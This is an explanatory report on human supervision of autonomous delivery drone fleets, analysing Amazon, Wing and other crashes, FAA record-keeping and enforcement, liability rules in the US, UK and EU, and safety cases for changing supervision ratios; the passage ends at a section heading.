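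Short delivery flights make a gradual handover easy. The outgoing supervisor can keep the drones already in the air while the incoming one takes each new departure, so nobody has to explain a flight halfway through. With 20 drones on six-minute trips, the new supervisor takes on a drone about every 18 seconds, and the old one has none left after six minutes. A drone with a problem should stay with the supervisor who knows about it until it lands.

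### If the software acts first

Operators can reply that a supervisor's daydreaming doesn't matter if software detects a failing battery and lands the drone. That is true for faults that designers anticipated and sensors can measure, but not for every problem.

| Problem | Why there may be no useful alert | Could a supervisor notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading | The value is within its limits | Only by comparing it with another source |
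| The data on the screen is out of date | The last values look normal | Only if the display shows the data's age |
| Batteries across the fleet drain slightly faster than usual | No single drone crosses its limit | Yes, if the display shows trends for the whole fleet |
| A crowd gathers for an event under a route | Nobody has given the software that information | Yes, from local news or a telephone call |
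| A parcel lands in the wrong place | The route and timing look right | Rarely, without a camera or a customer's complaint |
| The software chooses a bad response to a real fault | It carries out the response as designed | Sometimes, if there is time to override it |

According to *The Impact of Automation Failure*, the pilots of a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed in 2009 trusted the automation too much to notice in time that an altimeter had failed. Those pilots had a second altimeter and a window to check against, but a drone supervisor whose map and alerts both depend on the same faulty sensor has nothing to compare it with.

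Even an excellent supervisor can't notice a fault that looks normal on the screen. Suppose software handles 990 of every 1,000 dangerous faults, and the supervisor notices 80% of the remaining faults that are visible on the screen, about the soldiers' rate late in the quiet half. If all ten remaining faults are visible, the supervisor misses two. If seven of them look normal, the supervisor misses those seven and 20% of the other three, or between seven and eight in total. Greater alertness could reduce that number only to seven, but an independent sensor could reduce it further.

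Supervisors are most useful for problems that require information from outside the system or a view of the whole fleet. Such problems rarely require someone to watch a map continuously. An operator could instead have supervisors compare the forecast with the wind at each launch site every 15 minutes, look for unusual battery use and check for local events. This would give supervisors something to do and leave a record of whether they did the checks, though it still needs testing with working supervisors over full shifts.

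## What do delivery drone accidents show about supervision?

In the best-documented delivery drone accidents, a remote pilot could not have saved the first drone to crash, because there were only seconds to act or the drone hit something the pilot's screen didn't show. But in two cases another drone crashed minutes later, apparently for the same reason, and stopping the other flights after the first crash could have saved it. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Amazon and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents.

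### Two drones that switched off in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon, when one drone cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) attributes both crashes to false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software switched off the motors because it treated the drones as already on the ground. The NTSB gave the cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

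Without air resistance, a drone would fall 66 metres in about 3.7 seconds, which is too short for even an alert supervisor to react. If the drone's motors are off, none of the commands typically available to the supervisor would help.

Another sensor would have been more useful. Amazon's earlier model, the MK27, landed in customers' yards and had switches that closed when it touched the ground. Its software originally confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Futurism's *Droning On*. Amazon left the switches out of the MK30, which drops parcels from the air. If three sensors each wrongly indicated a landing on one flight in 1,000, and they failed independently, at least two would be wrong on the same flight about three times in a million flights. Two lidars with the same faulty software would not fail independently, which is why a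 mechanical switch is valuable.

Accounts differ on what triggered the false readings. Claims Journal, citing Bloomberg's review of NTSB documents, reports that the update made the sensors more prone to error in rain. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The difference matters because a supervisor can ground drones when it rains, but can't anticipate a fault with no visible trigger.

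The second crash differs from the first because it came four minutes later, and the first was a sign that every drone with the new software might be unsafe. The best response was to keep the other drones on the ground and land any already flying. Landing is risky when the height reading may be wrong, but a fall from ten feet does less harm than one from 183 feet.

Amazon continued customer deliveries for a month, which was reasonable if only the test drones had the new software. It paused them on 17 January 2025 to change the drones' software, but told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason". The company said its main concern was dust interfering with the altitude sensors. Deliveries resumed in April.

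### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's accounts of the two collisions. Its factual account of the first is republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
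| 07:30 to 08:00 | A mobile crane goes up about 1.25 miles from the launch site |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop near the crane, at about 200 feet |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, near the crane |
| About midday | The ground crew's next scan is due |

Amazon had planned the route at about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet, so the drones would have cleared it by about three feet at best. He estimated that the impacts happened lower, at 150 to 165 feet. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference or give a probable cause in its factual accounts.

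They also don't cover what the drones' sensors detected. The weather was clear and calm, with ten-mile visibility, and the crane had been standing for nearly two hours. Particle's *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in its systems. If so, the drones worked as designed, and the design didn't reliably protect them from a stationary crane. That is arguably worse than a broken part, because every drone in the fleet would have the same weakness.

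A supervisor watching a map of drones and air traffic would not have seen the crane. A live camera view might not have been enough either. At its top speed of 73 mph, the MK30 covers about 107 feet a second. If the supervisor needed ten seconds to notice the boom and act, and the link added a one-second delay, they would have had to spot the boom from nearly 1,200 feet away while watching that particular drone.

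People on the ground had a much better chance of preventing the first collision. Amazon scanned for obstacles at about 7 a.m. and noon, so an obstacle that appeared at a random time between scans would stand for two and a half hours on average before anyone looked for it. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes. A visual observer along the route would probably have noticed a crane this tall, but Amazon had permission to fly without such observers, and its twice-daily scans partly replaced them.

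The second drone took off seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. According to NTSB Reports, the crane operator had stopped work and was assessing the first strike when the second drone hit. He therefore knew about the hazard before the second drone took off, but he worked for a construction site, not for Amazon. If the first drone had carried a printed telephone number that was answered in the control room, a call from him might have saved the second aircraft.

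The NTSB's accounts don't establish when Amazon's remote pilot learned that the first drone was in trouble. When a drone loses contact in mid-route and nobody can explain why, the operator has good reason to hold other departures on that route, even though the drone may be flying home on its lost-link procedure. If one flight in 1,000 lost contact in this way, a service making 6,000 deliveries a day would need about six such holds a day across all its sites. That seems worthwhile to avoid sending another drone into the same crane.

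Amazon suspended flights in the area and planned to resume them two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Particle reports that the company added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions. AOPA, the private pilots' group, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". This is consistent with Amazon's finding that nothing had malfunctioned, because the problem may have been the system's design and the gap between scans.

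### Cables and walls near the customer

Several later accidents happened close to the delivery address, where a drone is low, near obstacles and hard to supervise.

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable" while climbing away after a delivery, according to Amazon, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The drone then made a "safe contingent landing", Amazon's term for an automatic emergency landing in which the drone looks for a clear spot and descends vertically. The collision damaged its propellers but injured nobody. Amazon reported it to the FAA and paid to repair the cable.

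On 4 February 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas. FLYING Magazine's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026) describes a resident's video in which the drone appears to move slowly towards the wall before debris falls. A slow approach might have given a supervisor time to order a hold, but only if the display showed how close the wall was. Amazon apologised and said it was investigating the cause.

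The accident in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, closely resembled the one in Waco. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It then crashed onto a neighbour's garage, according to Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*. Other reports say the drone hit a power line. A likely explanation, given in The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, is that it hit the cable first and became tangled in power lines when it came down. The power company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone.

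The customer, Jim Brennan, saw the danger before the drone hit the cable. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did," he told a local television station. His account is good evidence that someone with a view of the yard could have recognised the problem, but they would have had to act before the drone began to climb. The MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet, so if the cable was at 20 feet and the drone climbed at two metres a second, it would have reached the cable in about a second.

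Amazon's August announcement, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), promotes a detect-and-avoid system that lets drones "independently monitor airspace and make real-time safety decisions". Finding a helicopter in open sky is a different task from finding a thin cable above a drone in a back garden. A supervisor can best prevent collisions with cables before take-off, by marking an address as unsuitable or moving the delivery point. A person could do this from photographs of the garden, without time pressure and without watching any flights.

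### When the emergency response causes the crash

The usual automatic response to trouble is to land, which can create a new danger. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how this happened in an Amazon test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unintended takeoff, began to sway and crashed.

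The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. The automation had detected the danger above the drone and responded as intended, but this took the drone into the danger below. Tests are meant to find such problems, and this accident happened over a test site while customer deliveries were suspended.

The person in charge held a commercial pilot certificate and had 215 hours on the MK30, far more than the five hours that proposed Part 108 would require of a flight coordinator. He had flown for only one hour in the previous 30 days, but nothing in the report suggests that more practice would have helped. The NTSB still listed the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings, alongside the equipment on the ground. A count of "pilot error" in accident records would therefore include this crash, even though software appears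 to have started the descent.

On 29 September 2022, a Wing drone in Logan, Australia, made what the company called a precautionary landing and came down on a power line, where it caught fire and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. A supervisor who orders an immediate landing without a view of the ground could cause the same kind of accident. Once the drone is on the line, the supervisor can still limit the harm by calling the power company quickly.

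If a drone can descend by parachute, nobody has to choose a landing place, but safety then depends on the parachute working. In January 2019, a Matternet drone flying for Swiss Post came down in Lake Zurich under its parachute after an electrical fault. In May, the line connecting another drone to its parachute broke, and the drone crashed in Zurich near a group of young children. Nobody was hurt. A remote supervisor could not have repaired the line, and the January accident gave no sign of the problem because that parachute had opened and held. Swiss Post suspended its drone flights, and the parachute attachments were later strengthened.

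### What a supervisor could have changed

The table classifies each drone separately because, in the same accident, the next drone's crash could be preventable even if the first one's was not. Several entries are judgements, since investigators have not published what the supervisors knew.

| Drone | Time to act | What a supervisor could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024, first | Under four seconds | Nothing |
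| Pendleton, December 2024, second | Four minutes after the first crash | Probably prevented the crash by keeping it on the ground or bringing it down |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Probably seconds | Little or nothing |
| Tolleson, first | Seconds, with no crane on a map | Nothing from the screen, but a later ground scan could have prevented it |
| Tolleson, second | Over seven minutes before take-off | Prevented it by holding departures |
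| Waco | About a second | Only limited the consequences, which the automatic landing did |
| Richardson | Unknown, but the approach was slow | Possibly prevented it, with a view of the wall |
| Huntington Woods | About a second once it began to climb | Prevented it only by checking the yard first, otherwise limited the consequences |
| Logan, 2022 | Unknown | Limited the consequences by calling the power company |
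| Zurich, both crashes | Probably seconds | Nothing |

The clearest opportunities to prevent a crash required no flying skill. In Tolleson, the supervisor needed to know that something had gone wrong and have the authority to stop departures. A pause command like Wing's would have been enough because the second drone was still on the ground.

This kind of intervention also depends less on how many drones each person supervises than on how information reaches them. One person watching 40 drones can close a route as quickly as one watching two. However, a busy supervisor may be more likely to treat a lost link as routine. If several people supervise drones on the same route, the one who loses contact also has to tell the others.

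Software could close the route even faster by holding departures as soon as a drone disappeared unexpectedly. A person would then decide when to reopen it, which needs more judgement because it may depend on a telephone call, a visit to the site or a construction worker's description of what happened. So the Tolleson accident is a strong argument for being able to stop the fleet, but a weaker one for having someone watch it continuously.

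A company can also stop its fleet to apply the lesson of one accident everywhere. The collisions in Waco and Huntington Woods were a year and about a thousand miles apart, but both drones hit a cable while climbing away from a customer's yard. No supervisor on shift in Michigan could be expected to remember Waco and work out which yards had similar cables. That is a job for the company's safety staff, who can change the delivery checks for every address.

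### What the accident record leaves out

The NTSB declined to investigate the Waco collision, which it called a "non-action event" below its threshold. With limited staff, the agency can reasonably leave a damaged internet cable uninvestigated, but small accidents can reveal the same hazard as serious ones, and other operators had no NTSB report on Waco to learn from before the crash in Huntington Woods. The NTSB had also not opened a formal investigation into the Richardson crash when AeroXplorer published *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building*. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both the NTSB and the FAA are investigating the Huntington Woods crash.

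Some incidents leave even less evidence. DroneXL (2025) reports that another MK30 made an unplanned landing on a pavement in Goodyear, Arizona, days after the Tolleson collisions. The landing could have been a failure or a contingency procedure working well, depending on why the drone landed and whether anyone was walking there.

The public has learned little about supervision, even from full investigations. The NTSB's accounts of Tolleson include the drones' positions to the second and the model of the crane, but not how many drones the remote pilot was responsible for, what alerts appeared or when anyone tried to stop departures. With little extra effort, investigators could record the supervision ratio, the time of the first alert and every command the supervisor gave.

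Accident records also omit successful interventions. If supervisors prevented nine of every ten crashes that would otherwise happen, the record would contain only the tenth, and supervisors would look useless. When a supervisor pauses flights before a storm, for example, there is no crash for journalists to report. Near misses are missing as well. None of the accidents described here involved an aircraft with people on board, but that is little evidence about close encounters, because a helicopter pilot may never notice a small drone passing nearby. Operators' logs could help fill both gaps if companies recorded what the supervisor saw and what the drone would have done without the supervisor's order.

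The number of flights is as important as the number of accidents, and usually comes from the operator. As of November 2025, Amazon had not updated its public delivery total since passing 100 in 2023, according to FLYING Magazine. Outsiders therefore could not work out an accident rate when its drones hit a crane. By February 2026, the total was roughly 16,000, and four Amazon drones had hit a crane, a cable or a building since October. That is at least one collision per 4,000 deliveries.

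Kimmins reports that Amazon now makes nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and describes incidents as "extremely rare". At the earlier rate, Amazon would have about three collisions every two days, so the rate has probably fallen a lot, unless many small collisions never reach the news. Four accidents are too few to measure a rate precisely, and the number of deliveries understates how much the drones fly because it leaves out test flights and trips that end without a delivery. To compare operators fairly, a regulator would need their flight hours, take-offs and landings, and a common definition of an incident.

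## How does supervision help show compliance, and who is liable when it fails?

Every supervised shift leaves records, such as the time of a weather alert, the order to pause and the name of whoever gave it. The operator uses these records to show the FAA that it flies within its permissions. After a crash, investigators and lawyers use them to work out who could have prevented it. The company usually pays for the damage, but a supervisor can lose a licence or face prosecution even if someone else designed the system.

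### The records behind one delivery

The table uses the example of a single lunch delivery by a company that flies under conditions like those the FAA set for UPS. Because companies store different records, the last column gives the record that would prove each point, even where the FAA does not require it by name.

| Duty | Who or what performs it | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a rested, trained supervisor | The company's scheduler, and the supervisor, who must report being unfit | Duty log, training file and medical certificate |
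| Keep to the authorised supervision ratio | Software that assigns drones | Timed list of the drones assigned to each supervisor |
| Fly only a sound drone | A technician and the drone's self-test | Maintenance entry and test result |
| Load the approved route and geofence | Planning software, with a person confirming | Version of the file on the drone at take-off |
| Stay within weather limits | The supervisor, using forecasts and sensors | The readings on the screen and the time of each pause |
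| Give way to crewed aircraft | On-board software, or the supervisor in a system like UPS's | Sensor tracks and the drone's manoeuvre |
| Respond to alerts | The supervisor | Times of the alert, the acknowledgement and the command |
| Report an accident | The company's safety staff | The report and the preserved flight data |

The supervisor personally does less than half of this work, but under current rules the pilot in command is directly responsible for the whole flight.

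Some of these records are compulsory. Section 135.63 of the FAA's rules normally requires an air carrier to keep a file on each pilot's qualifications, medical status and flight time for at least 12 months. UPS must also log how long each pilot works with several drones. The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025), which outlines the proposed Part 108, includes record-keeping among a company's duties.

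Records are better evidence of what a supervisor did than of what the supervisor noticed. In a week with no interventions, an attentive supervisor and an inattentive one could leave identical logs, and an acknowledged alert proves only that someone pressed a button. The UPS exemption requires the pilot to maintain awareness of every drone, which no ordinary log can prove. Scheduled checks and simulated faults would give the company better evidence of awareness to show an inspector.

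A good log can also prove a breach. In the Wing experiment, a pilot who missed the report of strong wind could have let about 27 more drones take off, and a log would record each takeoff. A company therefore has a motive to store less, which is a good reason for regulators to specify the minimum it must keep.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommends in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) making flight data recorders mandatory on drones that fly autonomously, with nobody able to intervene, so that accident investigators can learn from the recordings. Supervised drones need recorders at least as much, because investigators have to separate what the software did from what the supervisor ordered.

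### Who has to report an accident

In the United States, NTSB rules require the operator to notify the agency immediately if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. The operator must file a written report within ten days and preserve the wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes them.

For flights under Part 107, the remote pilot must also tell the FAA within ten days about any serious injury or damage above $500 to property other than the drone. That rule doesn't cover paid deliveries under Part 135, whose reporting duties come from the NTSB's rules and the conditions of each company's approval. Part 108 would make the company responsible for reporting.

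The supervisor is often the first to know that something has gone wrong, so a company's procedures should list whom to call and tell supervisors to save the data. Relying on data from the wreckage is risky. After the light-show accident described below, the company recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their memory cards to the NTSB, but five more had probably sunk in a lake.

### How the FAA audits and punishes

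FAA inspectors can visit an air carrier at any time and ask for its records. To test supervision, an inspector could choose one flight and compare its records of the types listed in the table above, checking, for example, whether the person on the duty log was the one who acknowledged the alerts.

A company can break the rules without a crash. In August 2024 the FAA proposed a $73,000 penalty against Zipline, alleging that it had left ten employees who did aircraft maintenance or flight crew work out of random drug and alcohol testing over four and a half months in 2022 (FAA, 2024). The agency also proposed a $15.7 million penalty against Aery Aviation, which flies crewed jets, partly over missing maintenance documents (FAA, 2025).

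Breaking a condition of a company's own approval can be just as serious. In July the FAA (2026) proposed fining Southern Airways Express, a crewed airline, $263,750 for 29 flights with a faulty autopilot, which its operations specifications did not allow. An authorised supervision ratio should work the same way. If the FAA approved a ratio of 1:20, a company that ran a shift at 1:25 would be in breach even if every parcel arrived safely.

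Penalties add up because the FAA can fine an operator for each flight. The Southern Airways fine comes to about $9,100 per flight. In August the FAA (2026) proposed fining Gorge Drones $289,215 for 15 unauthorised flights spreading fertiliser, or about $19,300 each. At those rates, the fine for 27 departures in excessive wind would be roughly $250,000 to $520,000, though the FAA might well treat one late decision more leniently than repeated flying without a certificate.

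The FAA has become stricter about drone violations. It used to let careless operators correct many mistakes without a penalty if they were willing and able to comply. Since a bulletin of 21 January 2026, it must take legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime (Federal Register, 2026). Investigators write a report, their managers review it, and FAA lawyers decide whether to propose a fine or act against a certificate. The accused can appeal to the NTSB or the Department of Transportation, depending on the case, according to AOPA. A faster settlement scheme offers reduced penalties only to individuals with no previous drone violations, so a delivery company can't use it.

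This strictness can discourage companies from reporting near misses, since a company that expects a penalty for each admission has less reason to make one. Regulators learn about near misses mostly through these voluntary reports.

### One pilot and 500 drones

The enforcement case most relevant to supervision involves a drone light show. On 21 December 2024, one remote pilot was responsible for 500 small drones that Sky Elements flew over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes what happened.

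Shortly before the show, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The team worked on the wireless network, had all 500 connected about five minutes before showtime and restarted the fleet. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which the team removed. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The show's position was also off by seven degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience, and the fence setting was five metres instead of the company's usual one. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the crowd and seriously injured a child. The pilot let the remaining drones finish, judging that pausing the show would be more dangerous.

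The green lights were probably accurate for whatever they measured, but they evidently did not measure whether the drones had the right file, so even a log full of green lights could not have shown that they did. A delivery company can close that gap at almost no cost by checking the file version on each drone.

The FAA punished both Sky Elements and the pilot. Within days it suspended the waiver that let the company assign many drones to one pilot, according to FOX 35's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*. It later authorised the company to fly again, as FOX 35's *Universal Orlando drones* reports. In 2025 it suspended the remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations during the show (FAA, 2026).

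Accounts of the cause differ. DroneXL (2026) writes that the pilot failed to upload the correct files. The NTSB's preliminary report says only that the file had not gone out, and lists the changes Sky Elements proposed: more time on site to reduce pressure, a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to verify every step, and more training. Those changes suggest that the company had left a rushed pilot as the only check. The pilot may still have broken the rules, but the company, unlike a suspended pilot, can fix the conditions that made the mistake likely.

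### Four kinds of legal case

A single crash can lead to four kinds of case, each with its own test.

| Case | Who brings it | Main question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an aviation rule | The regulator | Did someone break a rule or condition, even if nobody was hurt? | Fine, suspension or loss of approval |
| Negligence | The injured person | Did someone fail to take reasonable care and so cause the harm? | Compensation |
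| Product liability | The injured person | Did a defect in the product cause the harm? | Compensation |
| Criminal offence | A prosecutor | Did someone commit a crime, often by acting knowingly or recklessly? | Fine or prison |

A company that flew 25 drones per supervisor without approval has broken a rule, but it isn't liable in negligence if nobody suffered harm. Even at an authorised 20 drones per supervisor, a company may be negligent if it knew that its supervisors were missing alerts.

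Suppose a drone's battery sensor reads too high, and the supervisor dismisses an alert about the battery. Forty seconds later, the drone loses power and falls on a pedestrian. The pedestrian's lawyer could argue that the supervisor was careless. The supervisor could reply that the previous hundred battery alerts had been false, which raises the question of whether the operator was careless to keep using such unreliable alerts.

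The operator is the most likely to pay damages. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and the operator may itself have been negligent in setting the ratio of drones to pilots, training staff or ignoring false alarms. The manufacturer may be liable for a faulty sensor, or for a display that made a real alert look like all the others. A data service provider could be liable if, for example, it sent the wrong wind speed, causing the drone to use too much power.

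Plaintiffs usually sue several of these parties at once. After the Lake Eola accident, the injured boy's mother sued the City of Orlando and four companies for negligence and product liability, according to DroneDJ's *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (2025).

In the United Kingdom, the pedestrian would not have to prove that anyone was careless. An aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. The Law Commission expects this rule to keep working for drones. It recommends that firms providing traffic services to drones be able to cover their own liabilities. It also asks the government to consider the risk of one pilot flying several aircraft when it reviews drone insurance. That makes sense, because one bad decision by that pilot could cause several crashes.

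Criminal cases are rarer. US federal law makes it a crime to fly a drone in a way that recklessly interferes with an aircraft carrying people, but a remote pilot's honest mistake would seldom meet that test. In the UK, the Law Commission calls the main offence of breaching aviation safety rules unnecessarily complicated and wants the government to reform it. The Commission also wants to widen the offence of hijacking so that it clearly covers someone who seizes a drone by hacking it.

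### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. A drone that began work in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive even if it injures someone in 2028, because the applicable directive depends on when the drone entered the market or service. Many fleets will therefore fall under both directives for years.

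The new directive treats software as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, which could include a feed of traffic or weather data. An operator that builds drones for its own use counts as their manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability on the grounds that it never sold one.

The injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

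- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A drone that drops onto a street in calm weather would probably qualify.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

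The company can rebut each presumption, and a detailed flight log would be its best means of doing so. The duty to disclose has a loophole, however, because it covers only evidence that the company has. A company that never recorded its supervisors' alerts has no record of them to disclose. In that case, the rule on excessive difficulty may help the injured person, but a legal minimum for flight records would help more.

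Manufacturers also stay responsible for software after delivery. They can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if it came from an update under their control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for a faulty update like the one behind Amazon's crashes in Oregon.

The directive covers injuries and private property but not property that people use exclusively for work. If an accident like the one in Huntington Woods happened in the EU, the owner of the garage could claim under the directive, but the company that owned the fibre-optic cable would have to rely on other national law. Someone whose only complaint was that the supervisor fell asleep would also have to rely on other national law, because the drone itself wouldn't be defective.

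The manufacturer of a defective drone owes the injured person full compensation even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. If a separate operator's supervisor missed the alert, the manufacturer must still pay in full and then recover any share from the operator. This gives the manufacturer much less financial reason to blame the supervisor.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame for a crash, which protects the technology's reputation. This happens when people blame the nearest human for something that person barely controlled.

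One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and early headlines blamed human error. But the automated system had information about the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. A delivery supervisor is in a similar situation when the map shows a drone's mistaken estimate of its own position.

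Certification can make the problem worse. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot has malfunctioned. The same could happen if a delivery company told its regulator that supervisors respond to alerts within ten seconds. A response that took eleven seconds would count as the supervisor's failure, even if three drones had raised alerts at once.

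Elish's article is about blame in the press and among the public, and does not set out to explain legal liability. Another of its cases shows why the difference matters. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief still suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

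The Uber driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down before the crash. A drone supervisor would usually have a better defence. The driver had only one car to watch, could see the road and could brake, whereas a supervisor may be following 20 drones on a map and have a "land now" button to intervene.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer before the public heard about it. By that reasoning, few people would blame a supervisor for a drone that switched itself off and fell in under four seconds. Supervisors are most likely to be blamed if they had a visible warning and a few minutes to act, as may have been true before the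 second drone hit the crane in Tolleson.

### Why some want a named person

The Law Commission would keep the legal title of remote pilot for anyone who can intervene in a flight, even if they do so only in exceptional cases. It considered a separate role of "flight supervisor" but rejected it for now, partly because the two jobs would be hard to tell apart. Without a clear line between them, the company, the manufacturer and the person on shift could each blame the others. For the same reason, the Commission says that if the government permits flights that switch between software and a pilot, the rules should state who is responsible before, during and after each switch.

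Duquette similarly warns that ambiguity in the proposed Part 108 would weaken enforcement. For example, the proposal would require supervisors to be "familiar" with airspace restrictions but sets no standard for proving that they are. Duquette argues that a dispatcher-style certificate would provide that standard.

These are good reasons to give someone clear duties, but they don't justify making that person responsible for the whole flight. The Law Commission's approach is open to this objection because it would treat someone as a pilot even if all they can do is press a button to stop the drone. For autonomous flights, it more realistically proposes requiring the operator to use a drone that can avoid collisions and keep to its limits by itself, since nobody could meet those duties by watching.

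### How far company responsibility helps

The FAA, as quoted by DroneXL, says Part 108 would "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". This answers most of Elish's objection. The company chooses the ratio, the software, the length of shifts and how many false alarms supervisors must tolerate, so it should bear the penalty when those choices cause a crash. Part 108 also partly meets the demand for a named person, because each company would have an operations supervisor with final authority.

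Fines alone may not change a large company's choices. In the earlier example of one million deliveries a day, moving from 1:20 to 1:40 saved $36.5 million a year. Cancelling that saving would take nearly 490 fines at the FAA's $75,000 maximum. Losing permission to fly would cost far more, so the threat of suspension probably matters more.

Blame could also shift to different people without being assigned more fairly. The operations supervisor might be blamed for a ratio that the finance department chose. A flight coordinator would have no FAA licence to lose, but the company could still dismiss the coordinator after a crash to show that it had dealt with the problem. A licensed pilot can appeal against a suspension to the NTSB, while a coordinator would have only ordinary employment law, which offers little protection in much of the United States.

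A fairer division would make the company responsible for the outcome of every flight and the supervisor only for specific acts within his or her control, such as working while drunk, falsifying a log or ignoring a clear alert with time to respond. The company's manual should list the corresponding duties. Before disciplining a supervisor, the company should have to show from its records what was on the screen, how many other drones needed attention and how many seconds the supervisor had to respond.

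## How could a regulator decide that fewer supervisors are safe?

Suppose a company applies to move from 20 drones per supervisor to 40. Each drone will get half as much of someone's time, and the regulator has to work out whether anything important will go undone. A good accident record doesn't settle this, because the company earned it with more supervisors. The company needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operation will still be acceptably safe. A practical way to build one is to go through the supervisor's job task by task:

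1. List what the supervisor does.
2. Find the hazard that each task controls.
3. Name what will control that hazard instead.
4. Test the replacement against a pass mark set in advance.
5. Raise the ratio in stages, and state beforehand what would reverse each increase.

The list should come from logs and from watching supervisors work, because job descriptions leave out some tasks. If a company reviewed 100 interventions and eight matched no task on its list, it would not yet know what work it was proposing to remove. The list might begin like this.

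| Task | Hazard | Possible replacement | Hardest thing to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flights in bad weather | A drone loses control or runs out of battery | Wind sensors and automatic limits | That the sensors catch local gusts and fast-moving storms |
| Hold departures after a drone disappears | The next drone meets the same obstacle or fault | Software that closes the route | When it is safe to reopen |
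| Order a drone to land | It comes down on a road or a power line | Landing sites stored on the drone | That the sites are still clear |
| Learn about a crowd | A drone falls among many people | A feed of local events and a staffed telephone line | That the company hears about unannounced gatherings |
| Call the power company or air traffic control | A small accident gets worse | One emergency desk for many sites | That someone answers when several sites call at once |

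Some of these replacements still involve people, but one emergency desk could serve hundreds of drones.

The regulator also has to look at the work left to the supervisor. If software takes over four tasks and the fifth can still affect 40 drones at once, the fifth limits how far the number of supervisors can safely be cut. The supervisor's shifts will be quieter, which may make the remaining task easier to miss.

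### Stopping flights in bad weather

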